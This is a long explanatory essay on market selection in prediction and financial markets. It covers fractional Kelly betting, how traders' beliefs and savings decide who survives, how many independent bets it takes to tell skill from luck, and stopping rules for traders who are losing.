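At full Kelly, the pessimist gains an average of 62.5% of their bankroll per bet, but the bankroll still shrinks over time, for the same reason it did for the accurate trader who staked half. With smaller stakes, the pessimist's money grows and the price comes down. If the price falls below $0.60, "yes" contracts are underpriced, which gives the optimist the edge, and money flows back to them. At very small stakes, this back-and-forth keeps the price near the true probability.

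For this to work, the true probability must lie between the two traders' beliefs. If both traders overestimate it, the one closer to the truth ends up with all the money, whatever fraction of Kelly they use, and the price stays too high.

### What later analysis of the same market settled

*Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) derives the condition for both traders to survive. Each trader's wealth must grow faster than the other's when the other has nearly all the money. In the example, this holds at any fraction of Kelly below about 0.85, so the pessimist can stay in the market without betting tiny amounts. If the two use different fractions, the less accurate trader's fraction determines whether both survive.

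They also proved that when both survive, the price never settles. It keeps moving between the two beliefs and, given enough time, gets arbitrarily close to both $0.30 and $0.80. Large swings are rare when stakes are tiny. But Kets and colleagues' result is about the average price over a long period, and someone who checks the market once sees only the current price.

Bottazzi and Giachini confirmed the conjecture using a continuous-time approximation of the market. As the fraction of Kelly approaches zero, the average price approaches the true probability and the price swings shrink toward zero, but at a fixed fraction the average generally still differs somewhat from the true probability. They repeated the simulation a million times at one hundredth of Kelly and found a small error toward the forecast of the trader with the lower log loss. They argue that the earlier simulations missed this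 error because each price depends heavily on the one before, which made the margins of error too wide.

The error in the average price is much larger at half or quarter Kelly, which Bottazzi and Giachini regard as more realistic. On the usual scale of risk aversion, a full Kelly bettor scores 1 and a bettor at one hundredth of Kelly scores between 75 and 120. In a well-known laboratory experiment, at most 6% of people scored above 1.37. The finding that the average price is almost exactly right therefore doesn't apply to plausible bettors, though the finding that both traders survive does.

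The average price can be further from the true probability than one of the traders' beliefs. With a true probability of 0.2, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.32, and stakes at 96% of Kelly, Bottazzi and Giachini found an average price of about $0.319, so the trader who believed 0.1 was closer. But they also proved that if both traders survive, the average price always has a lower log loss than either belief. By this measure, losing the worse forecaster makes the market's long-run average price less accurate.

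The effect of learning from the price depends on the trader's size. Bottazzi and Giachini considered a bettor who always adopts the last price as their belief. When this bettor was too small to affect the market, their money grew in every case the researchers computed. But if one of the two main traders does this, the price moves steadily toward the other trader's belief and stays there. This happens even if the imitator starts out knowing the true probability, because they gradually abandon it.

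### Traders who plan their saving

Economists have proved more general theorems about market selection for traders who also spend some of their wealth and decide how much to save. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) reports an earlier finding by Blume and Easley that when all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth in the market. If no trader does this, the winners need not be the most accurate. Sandroni showed that if traders instead choose their own savings and are equally patient, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are driven out of the market.

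In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can bet on or insure against every possible outcome. Only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in these economies. A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a factor of 0.95 values a benefit next period at 95% of the same benefit now.

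Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two into a survival index:

ln(discount factor) − (average log loss − lowest possible average log loss).

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses their whole share. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. One trader knows this but has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of −0.051. Another believes it is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an index of −0.030. The second trader wins, and the price goes to $0.50. In the simplest version of the model, the discount factor is also the share of wealth a trader keeps invested each period. The accurate trader therefore spends 5% of their wealth each period, which costs more than their better forecasts earn.

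Risk aversion does not appear in the index, which seems to contradict the results on fractional Kelly betting. The results differ because traders in a complete market can arrange in advance how much they will have after any sequence of events, and they give up wealth in sequences they consider unlikely. For example, a trader who gives each event a probability of 0.8 considers a sequence in which 60 of 100 events happen about 35,000 times less likely than a trader who gives each a probability of 0.6, and so keeps very little for that case. The ratio grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. Risk aversion affects how fast the first trader's wealth falls, but cannot stop it from approaching zero.

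Kets and colleagues point out that these theorems do not cover the traders in their model, who never spend anything and decide each bet without planning further ahead. Accuracy still decides who survives if it is judged by the probability a trader's bets imply, rather than the one the trader states, which helps reconcile the two sets of results. Bottazzi and Giachini show that a fractional Kelly bettor acts like a planner with logarithmic preferences whose belief changes with the price. At half Kelly and a price of $0.80, the pessimist who says 0.3 bets as if the probability were 0.55. This is closer to the true probability of 0.60 than the price is, so the pessimist's share of the wealth tends to grow.

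Comparing traders two at a time can also mislead. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, proved that among equally patient traders in a complete market, a trader loses their whole share if and only if they forecast less accurately than a Bayesian who combines everyone's beliefs. In one example, a trader always copies whoever has been most successful so far. If two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other, the copier always switches too late, because a new leader must first outperform the old one. These delays eventually cost the copier everything, even without fees.

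The theorems also assume that total wealth stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey shows that if total wealth grows or shrinks fast enough, risk aversion can affect who survives, and a trader who would otherwise vanish may take over the market. *Market Selection*, a paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research's site, finds that the market selection hypothesis holds if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but not much more generally.

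### When nobody can bet against the mistake

In an incomplete market, some bets are unavailable, and an accurate trader may have no way to profit from someone else's error. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two equally patient traders buy a single asset from a third. One buyer knows that each dollar invested returns $2, while the other is certain that it will return $3.

The over-optimistic buyer invests more of their wealth each period because the return looks so good. Both buyers earn the same actual return, so the one who invests more gets richer. The accurate buyer has half of the pair's wealth at the first date and about 2.5% by the tenth. The accurate buyer knows the other is wrong but cannot bet on it, because the only asset available pays both of them the same return. A separate contract that paid only if the return was $2 would make that bet possible. Blume and Easley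 admit that the example is contrived but say it still makes the point.

In a prediction market, anyone who thinks "yes" is too expensive can buy "no". This makes prediction markets better suited to market selection than markets with only one asset to buy, although limits on position size can still keep accurate traders from betting as much as they would like.

### Noise traders and lucky winners

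Economists call people who trade on worthless information "noise traders". In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) built a model in which such traders affect prices and earn higher average returns than rational investors. Noise traders' opinions change unpredictably, so anyone who bets against them risks the price moving further from its proper value. Rational investors therefore limit their bets, and the noise traders take on more of the risk they have created and earn a higher average return for it. In a prediction market, this risk matters most to traders who may have to sell before the market resolves.

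Blume and Easley argue that the 1990 model cannot show whether noise traders survive, although it is often cited as evidence that they do, because it takes the number of noise traders as given. They add that higher average returns do not imply survival, citing Leo Breiman's 1961 result that long-run survival depends on the average logarithm of returns. For example, the earlier trader who staked half their bankroll made an average profit of 10% per bet, but their bankroll shrank to $33. Noise traders who earn more by taking more risk may also see their bankrolls shrink. In the market that Kets and colleagues studied, by contrast, inaccurate traders survived by taking less risk.

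In a second paper, published in 1991, the same four economists argued that noise traders could thrive as a group even if each one eventually failed, because a lucky few would grow rich enough to raise the group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this works only if one assumes infinitely many traders from the start. For any fixed number of traders, however large, even the luckiest eventually lose their share.

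That result holds in the very long run, but in a market with hundreds of thousands of accounts that each make a few hundred bets, a handful of very lucky overbettors could still hold a lot of money. How soon they lose it is therefore as important as the fact that they eventually will.

Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that with infinitely many different opinions in the market, lucky traders can permanently displace skilled ones. In the main example, traders bet on the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and after each draw the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see into the urn, so they always know the exact probability. Each unskilled trader believes that red has some fixed probability and never changes their mind, and their beliefs together cover every value between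 0 and 1. They are all wrong, because the probability changes after each draw.

As a group, however, the unskilled traders do as well as the skilled ones. If ten of the first fifteen balls are red, the urn contains 11 red balls out of 17. The 100 Kelly bettors in the earlier simulation would have set almost the same price after the same results, so the skilled traders gain little from seeing into the urn.

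The outcome then depends on saving. Most unskilled traders think the price is wrong and they have found a bargain. If everyone is less risk averse than a Kelly bettor, this belief leads them to save more, and their group takes over. Prices still become accurate, and within the group the money goes to those whose fixed belief happens to match how often red comes up in the long run, which nobody could have known at the start.

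*Market Selection in Large Economies* (Massari, 2014), an early draft of the paper, covers the other cases. With logarithmic preferences, which lead to Kelly betting, both groups survive. If everyone is more risk averse, the skilled group takes over. The draft defends the assumption of infinitely many opinions as an approximation to a market that has not run long enough for similar strategies to be told apart. This is probably the more useful reading for prediction markets, because prices can be accurate even if the people who became rich were not skilled.

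### Traders who learn at different speeds

The traders in most of these examples have fixed beliefs. Easley and colleagues instead let traders learn, and have everyone stake the full Kelly amount. Their measure of performance is regret, which is a trader's total log loss minus that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight. A trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

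Even a trader who knows the true probability has some regret, because the observed frequency rarely matches it exactly. For events with two outcomes, their expected regret is about 0.5, however many bets they make. A Bayesian whose short list of possible probabilities includes the true one also keeps their expected regret within a fixed limit. Such Bayesians therefore drive out no-regret learners whose total regret keeps growing, even though the learners' average regret per bet approaches zero.

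If a Bayesian starts out considering every probability between 0 and 1, their forecasts approach the truth, but their regret grows like half the logarithm of the number of bets. Against a rival who knows the probability, their wealth share falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of bets. After 10,000 bets, it is about a tenth of what it was after 100. Blume and Easley also found that Bayesians with more quantities to estimate learn more slowly and lose out to those with fewer.

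A Bayesian who considers only a short list of possible probabilities loses their advantage if the true one is missing, and small mistakes in updating can be just as damaging. Easley and colleagues considered a Bayesian who slightly overweights the latest evidence half the time and underweights it the other half. The mistakes cancel out on average, but the trader's beliefs never settle, and any rival whose forecasts converge to the truth eventually takes their money.

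An inaccurate Bayesian can hold a lot of money for a long time. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while a no-regret learner considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. After a million bets, the learner had almost all the money. But the Bayesian held at least half of it for about half of the first 10,000 bets, because the Bayesian settled on 0.8 quickly while the learner was still trying out its options.

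How long a wrong trader lasts depends on how wrong they are and how fast their rivals learn. Against a rival with constant regret, Easley and colleagues estimate that survival time grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the error in the trader's probability. Against slower learners, it can grow as fast as 1/*ε*⁴. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 and the rival knows it. At full Kelly, a trader who believes 0.80 typically loses half their wealth relative to the rival in about 25 bets, while one who believes 0.71 takes about 2,900. Smaller stakes slow the loss but don't prevent it. Once the rival holds most of the money, a trader who believes 0.71 and bets half Kelly takes about 11,600 bets to lose half of what they have left.

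## How many bets it takes to separate skill from luck

Estimates of how long a wrong trader lasts assume ordinary luck. But over a few dozen bets, which can take anywhere from a weekend to several lifetimes, luck often matters more than skill.

### How fast the better trader pulls ahead

Suppose each event has a true probability of 0.60. One Kelly bettor knows this, a rival believes 0.50, and they start with equal money. Each time an event happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the rival's changes by a factor of 0.60/0.50, or 1.20. Each time one fails, it changes by 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. In logarithms these are a gain of 0.182 and a loss of 0.223, so the average change per bet is

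0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201.

This is also the rival's expected log loss minus the accurate trader's. The accurate trader is ten times richer than the rival when the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth reaches ln 10, or 2.303, which typically takes about 114 bets.

The table shows the same calculation for better rivals. Its last three columns give the chance that the accurate trader still has less money than the rival after a given number of bets.

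| Rival's belief | Average change per bet | Bets to a tenfold lead | Behind after 100 | Behind after 400 | Behind after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0201 | 114 | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 452 | 30% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 11,100 | 46% | 44% | 38% |

When the rival's error is small, the average change is close to the error squared, divided by 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true probability. Halving the error therefore makes the sorting take about four times as long. As a result, a market removes its worst forecasters quickly but takes far longer to sort the rest.

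The number of bets also depends on how much of the money accurate traders start with. If they start with 1% and everyone else puts the probability at 0.50, they typically need about 228 bets to hold half the money. The price is then $0.55, halfway from 0.50 to the true probability of 0.60.

### How often luck hides the difference

Blume and Easley split the logarithm of such a ratio into a steady drift and a random part that averages zero. For the accurate trader and the rival who believes 0.50, the drift after *n* bets is 0.0201 × *n*, and the random part has a typical size of about 0.199 × √*n*. After 100 bets the two are almost equal, at 2.01 and 1.99. The drift is twice the typical size of the random part after 400 bets and ten times after 10,000.

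After 100 bets, the accurate trader is ahead only if at least 56 of the events happened. The trader expects 60, but 55 or fewer will happen about 18% of the time.

The chance that the accurate trader is behind depends mostly on the typical lead at that point, and little on how many bets it took to get there. When the typical lead is tenfold, the accurate trader is still behind about 13% of the time. This is true both for a rival who puts the probability at 0.50, where reaching that point takes 114 bets, and for one who puts it at 0.55, where it takes 452. A smaller error by the rival makes the lead grow more slowly, but it also makes the two traders' bets more alike, so luck separates them less on each bet.

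A very large lead is unlikely to be luck. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the accurate trader's stays at 1 on average, because 0.6 × (0.50/0.60) + 0.4 × (0.50/0.40) = 1. The average would still be 1 if the comparison stopped as soon as the rival was ten times richer, but it would exceed 1 if the rival got that far ahead more than 10% of the time. So the chance that the rival is ever ten times richer is at most 10%, and the chance of ever being a hundred times richer is at most 1%.

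Those limits apply to one rival chosen in advance. In a market with thousands of accounts, at least one will probably have had a one-in-a-thousand run of luck, and it will be near the top of any list of winners.

### The test with flat stakes

Many people bet the same amount every time, so their profit adds up instead of compounding. A trader who stakes $1 on each even-money bet and wins 55% of them makes an average of $0.10 per bet, but the result of a single bet typically differs from that average by about $1. Over *n* independent bets, the expected profit is 0.10 × *n* dollars, and luck typically shifts the total by about √*n* dollars (the standard error).

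Under a common rule of thumb, a profit counts as evidence of skill if it is at least two standard errors above zero. The expected profit reaches that level when 0.10 × *n* = 2√*n*, which happens at *n* = 400 bets. The trader then expects to be $40 ahead, with a standard error of $20. Someone with no skill would do at least that well about 2.5% of the time.

Even 400 bets give the skilled trader only about an even chance of passing the test, since half of such traders will have below-average luck. An 80% chance requires about 800 bets. The number of bets needed depends heavily on the win rate. A trader who wins 60% of even-money bets reaches the two-standard-error level after about 100, and one who wins 52% needs about 2,500.

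A winning record is less convincing evidence of skill when skill is rare. Suppose 1,000 people bet by tossing a coin and ten others can pick winners 60% of the time. After 100 bets each, about 28 of the coin-tossers and five of the skilled traders will have won at least 60, so most of the impressive records will belong to people with no skill. After 400 bets, about five skilled traders will have won at least 240, and probably none of the coin-tossers will. This is why studies of real accounts look for persistence, meaning profits that continue in a second set of bets, as well as large profits in the first.

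A short record can be especially misleading when the bets are on near-certainties. Suppose a trader keeps buying "no" at $0.95 when the true chance of "no" is only 93%. They lose an average of two cents per contract, but they have a 23% chance of winning all of their first 20 bets and showing a small profit.

### What cautious stakes do to the speed

Fractional Kelly betting slows the sorting, but it reduces bad forecasters' losses much more than good forecasters' gains. The table compares two small traders whose bets do not move the price. Each event again has a true probability of 0.60. The accurate trader knows this and buys at a price of $0.50. The inaccurate trader believes the probability is 0.50 and bets against a correct price of $0.60.

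| Fraction of Kelly | Bets for the accurate trader to grow tenfold | Bets for the inaccurate trader to lose nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 114 |
| 1/2 | 153 | 452 |
| 1/5 | 320 | 2,790 |

At half Kelly, the inaccurate trader bets as if they believed 0.55. This halves their error and cuts their rate of loss to about a quarter. The accurate trader also halves their stake but keeps three-quarters of their growth rate, because growth peaks at full Kelly and falls slowly near the peak.

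Smaller stakes also make the accurate trader's record more reliable. After 100 bets at full Kelly, the trader has an 18% chance of ending with less money than they started with. The chance falls to about 6% at half Kelly and about 4% at one-fifth Kelly. Larger stakes concentrate money faster, but they also give luck a larger part in who ends up with it.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders who all bet one-fifth of the Kelly amount on events with a true probability of 0.5. After 150 bets, 69 of the events had happened. Full Kelly betting would have left nearly all the money with traders whose beliefs were between about 0.38 and 0.54. The smaller bets left wealth spread much more evenly.

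The cautious market's price also kept swinging instead of settling. It closely followed an average of past results in which each result counted 4% less with every later bet, so a result from 17 bets earlier counted about half as much as the latest one. The researchers chose the 4% by hand to fit the simulation. The full Kelly market, by contrast, in effect counted every result equally.

### Bets that win or lose together

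All these calculations assume that the bets are independent, which bets on the same election usually are not. Suppose a trader thinks the polls underestimate one party and buys contracts on that party in 30 states. Most of the contracts will pay if the polls are wrong in the way the trader expects, and most will lose otherwise. Thirty wins on one night would therefore mainly show that the trader made one correct judgment about the polls.

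If every pair of bets has the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* equal bets are worth only

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones when it comes to telling skill from luck. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty bets are worth slightly less than two. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is two in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty bets are worth about eight and a half.

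Correlation also affects how much a trader should stake. If all 30 contracts were certain to win or lose together, a Kelly bettor would treat them as one bet and divide a single stake among them. Someone who puts 3% of their bankroll into each has 90% of it on one event, and could lose that 90% to a single polling error.

Buying the same contract many times adds even less evidence of skill. A trader who buys "yes" 200 times over a campaign and holds every contract until resolution has 200 trades on record but only one outcome. They may have paid better prices on some days than others, but every contract pays the same.

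### From bets to years

The number of years needed is the number of bets divided by the number of independent results a trader gets each year. The table uses the 114 bets for a tenfold lead over a rival who is wrong by 0.10, and the 400 flat bets for a trader who wins 55% of the time. It counts each election as two independent bets.

| What the trader bets on | Independent bets per year | Years for 114 bets | Years for 400 bets |
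|---|---|---|---|
| One sports match or temperature reading a day | 365 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Central bank decisions, eight a year | 8 | 14 | 50 |
| A national election every two years | 1 | 114 | 400 |
| One ten-year question at a time | 0.1 | 1,140 | 4,000 |

The daily trader can learn within about a year whether they have a large edge. It may take longer, because a heat wave can make a week of temperature bets win or lose together. Frequent bets help less if the remaining mistakes are small. Against a rival who is wrong by only 0.01, a tenfold lead would take about 30 years at one bet a day.

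Someone who bets on ten-year questions can grow their money faster by taking many at once, but the speedup is smaller than the number of questions suggests. A Kelly bettor stakes 20% of their bankroll on a single even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, but they cannot stake 20% on each of 20 such bets open at the same time. If they spread nearly all their money equally across the 20, they typically need about 14 rounds, or 140 years, to grow it tenfold. A trader who made the same bets one after another, reinvesting after each, would need fewer than six rounds' worth of bets.

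Accurate forecasters may also have little reason to bet on distant events. A contract that costs $0.60 and has a 70% chance of paying $1 in ten years offers an average return of about 1.6% a year. In a bank account paying 4%, the same $0.60 grows to about $0.89 in that time. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, a forecaster who knows the price is ten cents too low does better by not betting, and so wins no money from the other traders.

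Traders can sell a ten-year contract early, once its price has risen, but that profit is weaker evidence of skill because it depends on other traders' opinions.

### Why asset markets take so long

Economists have tended to find market selection slow in financial markets, partly because shares never resolve. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy in which some investors have correct expectations and others are wrong about its average growth rate. When all the investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually lose out, but when Yan calibrated the model, the process was "excessively slow".

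As a rough example, suppose two Kelly bettors invest in a share index whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. One knows the average return and the other is wrong by two percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows on average by the error squared divided by twice the variance, or 0.02²/(2 × 0.20²) = 0.005 a year. That is almost the same as the change from a single bet between the traders who put the probability at 0.60 and 0.55. At that rate, the bettor who knows the average return would need about 460 years to build a tenfold lead.

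Trading more often does not help separate skill from luck. The mean and variance of daily returns are each about 1/250 of the yearly figures, so 250 daily returns provide no more evidence about the average than one yearly return. In a prediction market, however, 250 contracts on unrelated events provide 250 separate results.

When the sorting is this slow, small differences in behaviour can reverse it. Yan found that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, those who make large and lasting errors can come to dominate the market. In the share-index example, the accurate investor would lose their whole advantage by spending an extra 0.5% of their wealth each year.

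Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2005), in *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?*, studied investors who overreact to a worthless public signal and so become too optimistic at times and too pessimistic at others. Rational investors eventually drive them out, but it "takes a very long time". In Beuoy's simulated ball games, by contrast, a forecaster who overreacted to recent points nearly always lost money by the end of a single game.

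The difference is partly that a game ends. In the model of Dumas and colleagues, as in De Long and colleagues' model of noise traders, rational investors hold back because prices may move further from fair value before they correct. They own fewer shares than they would in a calmer market and buy bonds as protection, which limits how much they can take from overconfident investors.

Without a resolution date, prices can stay wrong for a long time. *Market force, ecology and evolution* simulated a share market with 1,200 investors who traded on their estimates of value and 1,200 who followed price trends. Prices moved around the underlying value, but some gaps lasted for decades. The simulation kept each trader's capital fixed, so it shows how long mispricing can last when no money moves to the better forecasters.

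According to the same work, a strategy whose average yearly profit equals the typical yearly variation in that profit needs about four years for its average profit to be two standard errors above zero. The bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets also needs about four years if they make 100 independent bets a year. Gaining influence takes longer than establishing skill, since capital that grows by 25% a year needs about ten years to increase tenfold.

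Selection in financial markets can be much faster when investors trade many risky assets than in earlier models with only one, according to *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013). Mistakes about many assets add up, much as mistakes about many independent contracts do. In the paper's calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. Measured by the logarithm of wealth, that is about as fast as making six full Kelly bets a year with a belief of 0.50 when the correct price is $0.60. A sports bettor who made the same error every day would lose the same share of their wealth in a week as the investor loses in a year.

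## When early losses lead traders to stop in time

A bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets needs about 400 of them before their profit is clearly more than luck. A losing trader can quit on weaker evidence, because further betting can stop being worthwhile before they are sure that they are a poor forecaster. If their bets have been small, they can leave with most of their money.

### Trading to find out whether one has skill

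In *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*, Jovanovic (1982) set out a theory of this kind of exit for firms. New firms discover how efficient they are by operating. The efficient ones grow and survive, while the inefficient ones decline and fail. The theory fits the finding that small firms grow faster than large ones but also fail more often. Small firms tend to be young, so one good or bad year can greatly change their owners' plans.

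Mahani and Bernhardt (2007), in *Financial speculators' underperformance*, built a similar model of speculators. Traders in the model know that most of them are unskilled, but don't know at first whether they themselves are skilled. In the working-paper version, they start small and use their profits or losses to decide whether to continue. Most lose money and stop, while the successful ones trade more. The model reproduces several facts about real markets, including that most speculators lose and that large ones do better than small ones, without assuming that anyone is irrational.

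Linnainmaa (2011) argues in *Why Do (Some) Households Trade So Much?* that a trader may even have good reason to make a bet they expect to lose. Suppose one newcomer in ten can win 55% of even-money bets, and the other nine win 45%. A newcomer who knows only this expects to lose an average of eight cents on a first $1 bet. If they planned to keep betting whatever happened, they would do better not to start.

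The calculation changes if traders plan to quit once they have 11 more losses than wins. A bad trader then loses $11 and stops. A good trader has an 89% chance of never reaching that point and continuing to earn ten cents per bet. On average, the trial pays for itself if a good trader would place at least about 1,100 bets. That would take about three years of daily sports bets, but well over a century of bets on central bank decisions.

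Linnainmaa estimated a model of this kind using records of Finnish households. The estimates indicate that investors trade to learn even when they are pessimistic about their ability. According to a longer abstract of the paper, their actual returns also understate their ability. Quitting can produce this bias, because someone who stops after an unlucky start never has a chance to improve their record.

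Learning can also give rational traders a reason to bet against each other, even though in theory perfectly rational traders would defer to the price and never do so. In Lubensky and Smith (2014), *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, rational traders bet to learn about their own skill from the outcome. Those who find they have little skill leave, and the others stay.

The average newcomer makes money only if skilled traders eventually win more than unskilled ones lose before they quit. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018), in a draft of *Learning Fast or Slow*, give an example with 21 new speculators a year. Twenty are unskilled, lose $1 each and quit after a year. One is skilled and makes $1 a year for ten years. Over their trading lifetimes, each year's newcomers make $10 and lose $20, an average loss of about 48 cents each. The skilled speculator would have to keep trading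 for more than 20 years for the average newcomer to come out ahead.

Quitting still sorts these speculators by skill quite well. Only one newcomer in 21 is skilled, but after the market has run for ten years, 10 of the 30 people trading at any time are skilled.

In a prediction market, traders' gains and losses add up to zero before fees. The average newcomer can expect a profit only if others are willing to keep losing, such as people who bet for fun or to insure themselves against an event. Without such people or a subsidy from the exchange, a newcomer needs reason to think they are better than average to expect a profit.

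### A stopping rule for even-money bets

Suppose a trader makes independent even-money bets, and thinks it equally likely that they are a good trader who wins 55% of them or a bad one who wins 45%. By Bayes' rule, each loss multiplies the odds that they are bad by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each win divides the odds by the same number. Only the difference between losses and wins matters. After 11 more losses than wins, the odds that they are bad are

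(0.55/0.45)¹¹ ≈ 9 to 1.

A bad trader wins 45 of every 100 bets and loses 55, so on average they fall behind by one bet for every ten they make. They take an average of 110 bets to reach the limit of 11 bets behind. About half of bad traders reach it within 77 bets, but one in ten takes more than 230.

How much a trader loses before stopping depends on the stake. A trader who bets a flat 2% of their starting bankroll is down 22% when they reach the limit, and can withdraw the rest. At 5% they are down 55%. At 10% they go broke with ten more losses than wins, one loss short of the limit.

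A trader could instead stake 10% of whatever they have left. This keeps them from going broke, but after a typical run of 110 bets they would still have lost about 81% of their money.

Quitting sooner saves money but turns away more good traders, as the table shows.

| Quit when losses exceed wins by | Odds of being a bad trader | Average bets for a bad trader | Bankroll lost at 2% stakes | Good traders who ever quit |
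|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 50 | 10% | 37% |
| 11 | 9 to 1 | 110 | 22% | 11% |
| 15 | 20 to 1 | 150 | 30% | 5% |
| 23 | 101 to 1 | 230 | 46% | 1% |

If skill is rare, quitting early makes sense. When only one newcomer in ten is good, quitting at a limit of five lets the trial pay for itself after about 680 bets instead of 1,100, even though more than a third of good traders will leave by mistake.

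A trader with a good record has reason to be more patient. Someone who is 20 wins ahead must then lose 31 more times than they win to reach the same odds of 9 to 1. *Learning (Not) to Trade* (Godina, Kassibrakis and Malamud, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which traders gradually learn their ability. In that model, experienced traders do best to postpone quitting even after bad results.

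Smaller differences in skill take more money to detect. If a trader's win rate is either 52% or 48%, they need 28 more losses than wins before the odds are 9 to 1 that it is 48%. A trader who does win 48% of the time would take about 700 bets to get there. At 2% stakes, they would lose 56% of their starting bankroll by then. To limit the loss to 22%, they would have to bet about 0.8% each time.

### When the rule works

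Small first stakes help only if results arrive quickly enough. A trader who bets only on central bank decisions would take almost 14 years to place 110 bets, and their forecasting ability could change in that time.

The bets must also be independent. A trader who stakes 2% of their bankroll on the same party in each of 11 states can reach the limit in one night because of a single polling error. They would lose 22% and learn little more than they would from one losing bet.

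Traders also need to compare their results with the prices they paid. At $0.80 per contract, the price implies 40 wins in 50 bets. A trader who bought one contract on each event and won 37 would have paid $40 and received $37, losing money despite winning most of the bets.

How much a single result reveals about a trader depends heavily on the price as well. Suppose a trader always buys at $0.90, and their true win rate is either 95% (good) or 85% (bad). One loss triples the odds that they are bad, since a bad trader loses 15% of the time and a good one only 5%. Starting from even odds, two losses at the start make the odds 9 to 1 that they are bad. It takes about ten wins to cancel one loss, so a record of mostly wins can still suggest a bad trader.

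Someone who buys long shots at $0.10 faces the opposite problem. If their true win rate is either 15% or 5%, they would have to lose their first 20 bets in a row before the evidence favored 5% by 9 to 1. A trader who wins 15% of the time has a 4% chance of losing all 20. Counting wins and losses equally would keep too many buyers of near-certainties in the market and scare off good buyers of long shots.

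Finally, a trader who wants to quit may still have money in contracts that won't resolve for months. Suppose they hold 500 contracts that cost $0.60 each, and bad news has reduced the true probability to 0.40. If market makers bid $0.39, the trader can sell for $195 and recover almost two-thirds of the $300 they paid. If the best bid is $0.25, they get only $125. They can instead wait for resolution, with a 60% chance of getting nothing.

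Traders in a liquid market also get an earlier but less reliable warning when the price moves against them long before the event.

### A rule that risks only half the bankroll

Under the stopping rule, a trader bets the same amount until they stop completely. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock propose a gradual alternative in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. The trader gives more weight to either their own forecast or the market price, depending on which has the better record.

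The rule works as if the trader split the bankroll into two accounts. The first bets the full Kelly amount on the trader's own forecasts. The second uses the market price as its forecast and holds only cash, because a Kelly bettor who agrees with the price never bets. The weight on the trader's own forecast is the first account's share of the total.

Suppose a trader has $1,000, puts $500 in each account, and assigns a probability of 0.70 to an event priced at $0.50. The Kelly stake is 40% of the betting account, or $200. A trader who averaged the forecast and the price to get 0.60, and bet the full Kelly fraction of the whole $1,000, would also stake $200.

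If the event happens, the betting account grows to $700 and the trader's weight rises from 50% to 58%. If it doesn't, the account falls to $300 and the weight drops to 37.5%, so the next bet at the same price and forecast would be $120. After five losses in a row, the account holds about $39 and the next stake is under $16. The trader still has about $539 in total and has almost stopped betting, without having to decide when to quit.

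The trader can never lose more than half the starting bankroll, because the second account never bets. Beygelzimer and colleagues derive this from their limit on log loss, applied to a "market" that contains only the trader's forecast and the price. Good forecasters who follow the rule always have at least half of what they would have had by betting full Kelly with everything, because the betting account alone holds exactly half of that amount.

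The starting weight doesn't have to be one half. A trader who puts 10% of their money into the betting account can lose at most that 10%. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest weighting the trader's own forecast and the market price by how much evidence supports each. If a trader has seen 20 similar cases and thinks the price reflects 180, their own forecast should get a weight of 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. A low starting weight is probably wise for most people. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that in the ProbabilitySports contest, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants.

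The guarantee assumes no fees. If the trader really keeps two accounts and pays trading fees from the betting one, the cash half stays safe. But fees can shrink the betting account even if the trader's forecasts are as good as the price.

The limit can fail if the trader calculates the weight from their forecasts and ignores fees. The weight then doesn't tend to fall unless they forecast worse than the price, so a trader who only matches the price may keep betting and paying fees. In the example, they stake 20% of their total money on contracts at $0.50. A fee of one cent per contract would cost them 0.4% of their money on each bet, enough to take half of it in about 170 bets. Topping up the betting account from the cash account would also break the guarantee.

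### Whether real traders quit when they lose

Research on investors in shares and futures shows that many losing traders quit. In *Learning By Trading*, Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2009) studied a large sample of individual investors in Finland over nine years. Some investors improved with experience, but a substantial part of the learning came from others who found out that they had little ability and stopped trading.

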